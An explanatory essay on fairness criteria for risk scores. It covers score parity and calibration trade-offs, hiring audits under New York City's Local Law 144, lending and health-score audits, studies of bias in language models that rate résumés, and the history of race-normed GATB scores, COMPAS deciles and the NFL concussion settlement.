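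In medicine, a low score can lead to a missed diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, using US survey data on about 18,000 people. Screening is worthwhile for patients with a risk above about 1.5%. Risk exceeds that threshold for 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients, or about 85% overall.

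Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would lower the risk threshold from 1.5% to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. About 9% of White patients would have a test that does them more harm than good. About 8% of Asian patients, 5% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Black patients would miss a worthwhile test. Most of these people have a risk fairly close to 1.5%, so the expected harm to each is small.

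Equalizing error rates can require a different risk threshold for each group. If a clinic screens all patients with a diabetes risk above 1.5%, it misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Screening White patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5% would make both rates 0.7%.

Matching the whole score distribution could lead to the same screening decisions as equal screening rates, but an Asian patient who asked about their risk would also get an estimate that was too low.

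### The dispute over base rates

Critics of parity argue that decisions should respond to real differences in need or risk. Hardt and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate lender would fail label parity when base rates differ. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) generally favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. They add that the benefits of a loan and the costs of a default fall mostly on the borrower's own community. If so, the best threshold overall is also the best for each group separately.

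Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative policy on every goal.

Defenders of parity can reply that the records are wrong. Suppose half of each group commits an offense, and the police record 80% of offenders in A and 40% in B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 20%, so a risk score calibrated to the records is twice as high on average for A as for B. A common mean of 30% would understate the true rate of 50%, but by the same amount for both groups.

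But if the police recorded 80% of offenders in both groups, the same records would mean that half of A and a quarter of B committed an offense, and equal scores would hide a real difference. Biased records therefore support score parity only if we have another reason to think the true rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can overstate the risk for Black people, especially for minor drug offenses. They note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those records are less biased.

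Another argument for parity is that, even if the records are accurate, the gap results from past injustice. People may be more likely to default because employers or landlords discriminated against them or their parents, and a lender that relies on the gap adds to their disadvantage. Hedden answers that a fair prediction can still have unjust results, and that the best remedy may lie elsewhere, such as in reparations, criminal justice reform or the tax code. A lender could also use different risk thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise accept that separate lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

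A lender that knows each applicant's group can equalize approval rates by using separate thresholds, without distorting its forecasts. The argument from injustice therefore supports label parity more strongly than it supports score parity, except where the score itself determines how someone is treated, as when it sets an insurance premium.

A third argument is that some benefits are owed equally, whatever the outcomes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Maximizing attendance gets 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides gets 710 more people to court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say no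 single choice is correct. Many people would probably accept 20 fewer appearances to divide the rides equally, but the case for equal division would be weaker if it meant 300 fewer.

Hedden makes a more general argument with the two rooms of coins. Predicting each flip from the coin's label and ignoring the room seems perfectly fair. With a threshold of 0.5, this procedure predicts heads for 60% of the coins in room A and 50% of those in room B, which violates label parity. It also violates nine other criteria, including equal error rates. If a perfectly fair procedure can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, calibration is the only one this argument doesn't rule out as necessary.

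Hedden acknowledges that the rooms differ from real groups in important ways. Chance decides who is in each room, whereas race and gender influence people's lives and have been the basis of oppression. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives the chance for that coin, while a credit score depends on how other people with similar records behaved.

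I think Hedden's example does establish that unequal scores aren't proof of an unfair prediction.

It concerns predictions, not how anyone should use them, so it doesn't settle whether a particular loan program should aim for parity.

Calibration also has weaknesses. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. If people of different races default at similar rates within each neighborhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness. It argues that we don't consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

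### Parity among people with the same income

Conditional score parity is a middle position that allows score differences between groups when a legitimate factor, such as income level, explains them. It requires equal score distributions only among people with the same value of that factor. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a hypothetical lender.

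| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Label parity holds overall, but at every income level men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan. If the lender approved 70%, 50% and 30% of both sexes at the three income levels, it would approve 40% of men and 60% of women overall. Conditional parity and overall parity can require opposite changes.

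Conditional parity is compatible with calibration if the groups have equal base rates at each level of the conditioning variable. Suppose 70% of high-income applicants, 50% of medium-income ones and 30% of low-income ones would repay, whatever their sex. Using these rates as scores satisfies both conditions. But if men and women with the same income repay at different rates, the proof about calibrated scores applies within that income level, and scores cannot satisfy both conditions.

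Deciding which factors are legitimate is hard. If employers have underpaid women, comparing women only with men on the same income carries that disadvantage into lending. Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice of factors to the user. A firm could add factors until they accounted for almost any gap, and each added factor would leave fewer people in each comparison.

The size of the violation also depends on how an auditor combines results across income levels. Ghassemi and colleagues measure the distance between the two score distributions at each level and then combine the distances, for example in a weighted average. Suppose the distance is 0.20 among high-income applicants and zero at every other level. Weighting each level by the number of men in it would give an average of 0.02, while weighting by the number of women would give 0.12.

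### Coming close to all three criteria

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) tried to get as close as possible to score parity, separation and sufficiency at the same time. They sorted scores into 50 bins and used an algorithm to set the probability of moving a member of each group from one bin to another. The algorithm moves scores as little as possible while limiting three gaps between groups in every bin: the share of each group's members who fall in the bin, the same share among members with each true outcome, and the rate of positive outcomes among members in the bin.

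They tested the method on census data from western US states, aiming to halve each violation. The table shows the largest gap in any bin of the test data before and after the adjustment, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Score parity | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.7, 1.3 | 3.6, 2.3 | 19.9, 15.1 |
| Health insurance | 6.0, 3.2 | 6.8, 5.8 | 37.3, 20.5 |
| Moving house | 1.8, 1.5 | 4.7, 3.3 | 19.7, 17.4 |
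| Poverty | 2.5, 1.5 | 4.0, 2.3 | 13.1, 11.7 |
| Public health coverage | 3.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 2.4 | 15.9, 14.4 |
| Travel | 3.1, 2.1 | 4.0, 2.7 | 17.4, 14.8 |

Every violation shrank, but by less than half, and the chance that a random positive case ranked above a random negative one fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. In a separate comparison on poverty data from eastern states, the sufficiency gap rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.5 points.

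Hsu and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible in practice, but the remaining sufficiency gaps of 12 to 21 points suggest otherwise. The score parity gaps also look small partly because each bin holds few people, and they can add up across bins. With 50 bins and a limit of 1.3 points per bin, selection rates could still differ between groups by about 32 points at some threshold.

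This also explains how the results fit with the impossibility theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Hsu and colleagues say they avoid such strict trade-offs because they count people in each bin instead of adding up scores. But a group's base rate is the sum, over all bins, of its share in the bin times the rate of positive outcomes there. If both numbers matched exactly in every bin, the base rates would have to be equal. With B bins,

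difference in base rates ≤ largest gap in sufficiency + (B/2) × largest gap in score parity.

For the income data, the right-hand side is about 47 percentage points. The limits were loose enough to allow a large difference in base rates.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive a more useful limit for yes-or-no decisions. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

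difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If two groups have base rates of 40% and 20%, and one group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, the gap in selection rates and the gap in error rates must add up to at least 10 points. A lender could accept all 10 points as a difference in selection rates, or divide them between selection rates and error rates.

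In the best possible trade-offs computed on two sets of income data and on COMPAS, making error rates exactly equal reduced predictive power only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, because its decisions had to become as inaccurate as the other group's.

### Why passing a finite checklist is not enough

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests, such as equal averages and equal selection rates at a few thresholds, can guarantee that two groups have the same distribution. An auditor might settle for such a list if they can't demand every criterion exactly.

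The earlier example in which one group scored 0.2 and 0.8 and the other scored 0.4 and 0.6 contains the main idea. At the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the differences between the groups' shares are

0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5.

A test gives each score a weight and compares the groups' average weights. The gap between these averages equals the sum of each weight times the difference between the groups' shares at that score. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 compare mean scores, and weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 compare selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. Both sums are zero. Using the differences as weights gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. This sum of squares is zero only if every difference is zero, so for any two distributions that differ, some test gives a nonzero sum.

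Checking three thresholds is enough to show that two score distributions are equal when there are only four possible scores, but when there are infinitely many, two different distributions can agree at every threshold in any finite list. The theorem applies to all the information a model has about people as well as to their scores, and it holds even when base rates are equal.

Matsui Smola and Smola describe the result as proof that no finite checklist can certify fairness. That follows only if fairness requires the groups' distributions to be equal, which critics of parity deny. An incomplete list can also be very informative. When Matsui Smola and Smola chose the most revealing tests for the COMPAS data, passing just two would have left a difference between Black and white defendants too small to measure.

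## What hiring, credit and health audits compare

Few audits compare whole score distributions. US employers usually compare selection rates at the threshold they used, while New York City has employers compare groups using the median score as the threshold. Fair-lending reviews often compare average scores. Software for auditing a Scottish hospital-admission score compares groups at 100 thresholds.

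### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, also called the 80 percent rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. US federal employment agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the ratios for the lower two are 0.83 and 0.75, so only the last group is below the 0.8 threshold.

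Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio of selection rates doesn't prove discrimination. According to Fairlearn, somebody still has to show a causal link between the statistic and the alleged discrimination.

The rule tests for approximate label parity, and it is lenient when nearly everyone passes. If an employer selects 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.94, even though people in the second group are 2.5 times as likely to be rejected.

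Ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In a made-up audit in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women. Their selection rate of 41.2% is 0.79 times the 52.2% rate for White men. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

### New York City's median test

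That notice sets out how employers must comply with Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

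If the tool itself selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives them scores, the auditor finds the median score m of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above m:

scoring rate = P(S > m | G = g).

A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In New York City's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. The ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and, when combinations of sex and race or ethnicity are compared, 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish these numbers and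 keep using the tool without violating it, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The median test can miss a gap at the top of the scale. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job.

| Score | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 95 | 10 | 0 |

The median of all 200 scores is 50, halfway between the two middle scores, 40 and 60. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But an employer with a threshold of 90 would select 10% of A and nobody from B. If scores were unrelated to group membership, all ten top scorers would belong to the same group about once in 650 times.

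The 200 loan applicants from earlier would also get a perfect 1.0, even though the groups' selection rates differ at a threshold of 0.8. The test amounts to label parity with half of all applicants selected, whereas an employer might interview only one in twenty.

Tied scores can also make the ratio jump. If one more person applied to the employer and scored 60, the median would rise from 50 to 60. Only the ten people who scored 95 would then be above the median, and the ratio would fall from 1.0 to zero. Such jumps are especially likely with tools that give everyone a whole number from 1 to 5.

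### From averages to medians

The city's first draft, published in September 2022, compared average scores. Morgan Lewis' *New York City proposes new rules to clarify law on employers use* (2022) quotes the formula, which divides a group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group. After a public hearing, the department switched to the median test in a second draft that December and kept it in the final rule of April 2023.

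The change was an improvement because a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 60 and 40 points, their ratio is 0.67, but a vendor could raise it to 0.88 by adding 100 points to every score, without changing the ranking. The share above the median would stay the same. The averages in the last example would not have revealed the gap at the top either, since they are 53.5 and 50, a ratio of 0.93.

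Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both tests are unreliable. In one of their examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but standard deviations as far apart as 2 and 18. Both tests then give a ratio of exactly 1, although a threshold of 60 selects 29% of the group with more varied scores and practically nobody from the other.

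They also studied real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a threshold of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked each model by gender and by ethnicity, which makes 20 comparisons. In four, the median test and the company's threshold gave different results on whether some group's ratio was below 0.8.

| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at median | Ratio at threshold of 50 | Average ratio over all selection rates | Share of selection rates with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
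|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

The median test missed a violation for models 1, 3 and 5, though only narrowly for model 1, where the ratio was just above 0.8. In the company's other 16 comparisons, it agreed with the result at the actual threshold.

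The last two columns show the measures that Filippi and colleagues propose instead, with a tentative pass mark of 0.8 for both. The average ratio would also have passed models 3 and 5, which the median test most clearly misjudged. The share of selection rates fails all four models, including model 2, whose actual decisions were well within the rule. An auditor who knows the threshold should just test it, as Filippi and colleagues also say. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits of this kind.

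### Published audits and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. Low ratios will often occur by chance, because an audit can compare 14 combinations with whichever scored highest and some groups are tiny, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate.

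Missing data could also make the published ratios too high. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If a group has 100 known members, 50 of them selected, and another 50 applicants are unclassified, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, depending on how many of those 50 belong to the group and how many of those were selected. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 when they assumed the worst case for each group in turn. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the unclassified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

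The rule allows audits to use test data if an employer has too few records. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function instead of using real ones, so their audits could provide no information about the tool.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set different thresholds, which makes the sample median unrealistic as a cutoff, and they recommend measuring disparities at every point in the distribution. A pooled audit could also show a gap that no single employer has, or hide one that several have. Fairlearn cites graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had a higher overall admission rate but only four of 85 departments showed bias against women. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments.

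Compliance is hard to judge because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no enforcement action by the city. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

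The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division for complex investigations, and it lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Stricter enforcement would make employers publish more audits, but it wouldn't make the median test better at finding gaps among the top scorers.

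### Average scores in lending

US fair-lending reviews use a ratio of approval rates much like the four-fifths rule, under the name adverse impact ratio. For scores, interest rates and credit limits, where there may be no yes-or-no decision to compare, analysts often use the standardized mean difference:

SMD = (average in the group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation may come from all applicants or be pooled from the two groups. Dividing by it makes scores on different scales comparable. A lender that linearly converts probabilities into points from 300 to 850 gets the same result on both scales.

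For the 200 loan applicants, the two groups' average scores differ by 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so the standardized difference is −0.12. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. By that standard the gap is negligible, even though approval rates differ fourfold at a threshold of 0.8.

The measure works better when both groups' scores are roughly normal with the same spread. The standardized difference then determines the selection rates at every threshold. With a difference of 0.3, they are:

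| Selection rate in higher-scoring group | Selection rate in lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 0.46 |

The same gap in scores passes the four-fifths rule at a lender that approves nearly everyone and fails it badly at one that approves very few. A lender choosing between models before setting a threshold can therefore learn something from the standardized difference that it couldn't learn from a single approval ratio. But equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates, so the lender should also compare the groups' score distributions.

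### A hospital-admission score at 100 thresholds

Each month, SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) uses electronic health records to predict people's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that family doctors can look up a patient's score and may offer closer follow-up to those at high risk. No single threshold decides who gets help, so an auditor has no obvious selection rate to compare across groups.

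SPARRAfairness, the software for auditing the score, compares whole distributions instead. Its documentation (2025) describes a function, *demographic_parity*, that takes the scores of two groups and, by default, places 100 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest score. At each threshold, the function calculates the share of each group scoring at or below it, along with an approximate standard error. It returns the two groups' distribution functions as a table.

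This function would show a gap of 10 percentage points for the 200 job candidates at 63 of the 100 thresholds, all between 60 and just below 95. By contrast, Fairlearn's function for measuring gaps in demographic parity accepts only yes-or-no predictions.

If 90% of patients had a risk below 20% and the scores ran from 0 to 100%, about 80 of the 100 evenly spaced thresholds would cover only the remaining tenth of patients. This suits a service that acts only on high risks, but an auditor interested in typical patients would need more thresholds at the lower end. Each standard error applies to a single threshold, so a few of the 100 comparisons may look significant by chance.

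A gap between two groups' SPARRA scores can reflect a real difference in risk. Older people, for example, have more emergency admissions. An auditor needs to know who was later admitted to judge whether a gap is justified. Even these records can mislead, because a doctor who acts on a high score may prevent the admission it predicted. If one group received more of this care, the score would seem to overstate that group's risk.

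### Language models that rate applicants

Employers now use language models to grade résumés, and the impact ratio is one way to audit them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares how GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now older models, and Match Score, a specialized hiring model, score job applicants. It calculates impact ratios from scoring rates, as in New York's median test.

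The last two columns show what these ratios could mean for scores and for more selective employers if two groups are equal in size and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Model | Reported impact ratio | Implied gap in average scores, in standard deviations | Implied ratio if the employer selects the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, by race | 0.774 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, by race | 0.773 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
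| Match Score, lowest for race, gender or both | 0.906 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Even Match Score would only just satisfy the four-fifths rule at an employer that interviews one applicant in ten. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so an employer should calculate the ratio at its own threshold. The reported ratios have uncertainties of ±0.071 for GPT-4o and ±0.041 for Gemini, so either ratio could be slightly above 0.8. For combinations of race and gender, every language model tested had a ratio below 0.8.

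An impact ratio can't show whether a model reacted to race or to other differences between applicants' résumés. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same résumé under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models how qualified each candidate is. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often a model answers "yes" to Black and White versions of 24,024 résumés.

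A gap in scores and a gap in selection rates can differ greatly in size. Suppose a model takes one point off every résumé with a certain kind of name. This changes the decision only for résumés that would otherwise have passed by less than a point. If 4% of those with such names are in that position, their selection rate falls by four percentage points, and if none are, it doesn't change.

It also matters which résumés a model treats differently. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings of résumés with and without names. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman. That penalty changes no decision if the candidate would have been rejected anyway. A DeepSeek model rated a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job higher than the nameless version only when the name was female, and a higher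 rating for a strong candidate can change who gets the job.

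## Scores normed within groups, and the law on adjusting them

In the 1980s, public employment offices in many US states reported job seekers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) as percentiles within each racial group, so that the scores would have the same distribution in every group. Congress banned this practice in 1991, and the ban still limits what an employer can do about unequal scores.

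### Percentiles within racial groups

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999) reprints a December 1991 notice describing how the system began. For decades, employment offices had used short versions of the GATB with separate cutoffs for about 450 occupations, and had referred minority applicants to employers in proportion to their numbers in the local pool. In 1981, the U.S. Employment Service began encouraging states to use the full test for all job referrals and to rank applicants by score. It kept referrals proportional by norming the scores within groups.

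An office first combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's group, which was Black, Hispanic or other. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their groups, so they had the same priority for referral.

Within-group percentiles have the same distribution in every group, because a tenth of each group falls in each tenth of the percentile scale. Replacing each applicant's score with the average of the groups' scores at the same within-group percentile would put applicants in the same order.

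The distributions were equal only in the norm groups, the samples used to calculate the percentiles. These were people already working in various jobs, not applicants for a particular job. A committee of the National Research Council tested the national norms on workers in 72 jobs, setting the threshold in each job so that half of the non-minority workers passed. In the median job, 55% of the minority workers passed.

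Employers received the percentiles without the applicants' groups or the conversion tables. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a critical magazine article, describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of test takers nationwide. The committee also called it deceptive not to tell applicants that norms differed by group.

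### What the 1989 report found

Some lawyers, including Wm. Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered within-group scoring intentional racial discrimination. The Department of Labor asked the National Research Council to review the system, and the council's committee reported in 1989. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of that report, estimates that GATB scores correlated on average 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of the jobs studied.

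With a correlation of 0.3, predictions from test scores are often wrong. Someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance. A study of 136 carpenters shows who was affected by the errors.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
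| Poor workers who passed | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who passed but worked poorly | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Good Black carpenters were much more likely to fail than good white ones, which suggests that the test was unfair to Black workers. But Black carpenters who passed were also more likely to do poorly on the job, which suggests that the test overrated them. The dispute over COMPAS 27 years later came from the same two ways of counting errors. The samples were small, the cutoffs were arbitrary, and the supervisors who rated the carpenters may have been biased.

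The committee considered it unfair that able workers in lower-scoring groups were rejected more often. One remedy is to adjust scores so that equally good workers have the same score distribution in every group, a condition called separation. When a test predicts weakly, this adjustment is close to the one that produces score parity.

To see why, measure test scores and job performance in standard deviations. Suppose the correlation is r in both groups, and the same line predicts performance from the test. If the minority group's average score is lower by m, its average performance is lower by rm. Among people with performance y, the average test score is ry in the majority group. In the minority group it is

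−m + r(y + rm) = ry − (1 − r²)m.

Adding (1 − r²)m to every minority score therefore equalizes the average scores of equally good workers across the two groups, while adding m equalizes the average scores of the groups as a whole. With r = 0.3 and m = 1, the two adjustments are 0.91 and 1. If r were 0.9, the first would fall to 0.19 while the second stayed at 1, so score parity would overcorrect.

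The committee then estimated the effects of each ranking if an office referred 20% of majority applicants. It assumed that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average. In the first scenario, the test predicts equally well for both groups. In the second, the test predicts less well for minority workers, overrates them somewhat, and gives them less varied scores.

| Ranking | Minority applicants referred, first scenario | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred, second scenario | Correlation with performance |
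|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 0.22 | 3% | 0.23 |
| Within-group percentile | 20% | 0.20 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Adjusted to match equally good workers | 19% | 0.20 | 16% | 0.19 |

The correlations are lower than 0.3 because these scenarios use the few studies that reported results by race. In the second scenario, within-group scoring refers 18% of minority applicants instead of 20%, because national norms equalize the groups' average scores but not the spread of their scores.

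The table keeps the majority's referral rate at 20%, so it doesn't show who would lose a referral. Suppose 700 majority and 300 minority applicants compete for 152 referrals. Under the first scenario, ranking by raw scores refers 140 majority and 12 minority applicants. Ranking by within-group percentiles refers 106 and 46, so 34 majority applicants lose a referral. The average expected performance of the people referred falls from 0.28 to 0.26 standard deviations above the majority average.

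The loss was so small that the committee thought ranking by raw score harmed minority applicants far more than it helped employers. The committee added that the loss would matter more if employers had 10 or 20 good candidates for each opening.

The National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, another chapter of the report, recommends keeping score adjustments for Black and Hispanic applicants but changing how offices report the scores. Each applicant would get a percentile labeled with its norm group and an estimate of their chance of being a better-than-average worker. A Black applicant and a white applicant in the middle of their own groups might both be at the 50th percentile but have chances of 40% and 50%, respectively. This is a sensible answer to the problem of misleading scores, since the estimate preserves the predictive information that score parity removes.

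The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer asks for four candidates and gets six. Nobody loses a referral, but two more people compete for the same jobs.

### The ban in section 106

In July 1990, the Department of Labor proposed suspending the GATB for about two years while it improved the test. Many of the 1,523 responses opposed the suspension. The department was still considering whether to keep within-group scoring when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

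Section 106 of the Act bars employers from adjusting scores on "employment related tests", using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The department told the programs it funded to stop within-group scoring at once but let them keep using the test. About 30 states were using the ranking system by then, some in only one office.

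The law's wording covers both usual ways to equalize selection when an employer knows each applicant's group. Averaging scores by position counts as adjusting scores, and setting separate thresholds counts as using different cutoffs. The committee's plan to combine two rankings would probably have been illegal too, because some people would have qualified only through an adjusted score.

The same statute, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-166* (1991), confirmed that workers could sue over employment practices with a disparate impact. An employer using raw GATB scores could therefore face a lawsuit over referral rates of 20% and 4%, but could not close the gap by rescoring the test. The employer could still give the test less weight, add other criteria or choose a different test. The department recommended making GATB scores only one factor among several.

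Section 106 may cover a model that scores résumés, depending partly on whether the model is an "employment related test". An employer would be unwise to assume that it isn't, since such a model serves the same purpose as the GATB. The section doesn't apply to lending, insurance or criminal justice.

### COMPAS and the NFL settlement

COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, also compares people with their own group, in this case others of the same sex. Its developer converts each raw score into a decile from 1 to 10 using a norm group of that sex. A decile of 8 means that the person's raw score falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the norm group. The male and female norm groups therefore have the same distribution of deciles.

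When scores are normed separately by sex, a man and a woman in the same decile can differ in risk. If women have lower raw scores on average, a woman needs a lower raw score than a man to reach the same decile. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS found that about 48% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men. Separate norms would produce this kind of gap, though they may not explain all of it. A judge who assumed that a decile score of 8 meant the same risk for both sexes would overestimate the risk for women.

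The choice of norm group also affects a person's decile within one sex. EPIC, a privacy organization, obtained a report comparing people in Wisconsin's correctional system with a general norm group drawn from probation, parole, prisons and jails. Wisconsin prisoners scored higher than the norm group, and people under supervision in the community scored lower. With the same answers and criminal record, a prisoner would therefore tend to get a lower decile if compared only with other prisoners instead of the general norm group.

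Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, argued that COMPAS violated his right to due process by taking gender into account. The state's supreme court rejected this in 2016, partly because using gender made the predictions more accurate. Accuracy is a good reason to include sex when estimating risk. It is a weak reason to compare people only with their own sex, because if women have lower raw scores and reoffend less often, separate norms remove a real difference in risk from the deciles.

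In the National Football League's concussion settlement, within-group norms worked against Black players. Retired players could claim money for dementia if they scored far enough below normal on cognitive tests. Clinicians often used norms that assumed a lower normal score for Black people, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to qualify.

Suppose the norms set the average score at 100 for white men and 90 for Black men, with a standard deviation of 15 for both, and a claim requires a score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the player's group. A white player then qualifies below 77.5 and a Black player below 67.5. If both have a raw score of 75, only the white player gets paid.

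This adjustment uses the same arithmetic as the GATB's. Both raise the reported scores of Black test takers, but a higher score helps a job applicant and hurts someone who has to show an impairment. Equal score distributions therefore do not guarantee that the lower-scoring group benefits.

The norms were meant to keep doctors from diagnosing dementia in healthy people whose scores were low because of poor schooling. But race is a crude substitute for schooling, and a player's decline depends on his own earlier ability, not on the average for his race. Two retired Black players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. In 2021 the league agreed to drop the race-based norms, and a judge approved the change in 2022.

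### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group, without adequate justification. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

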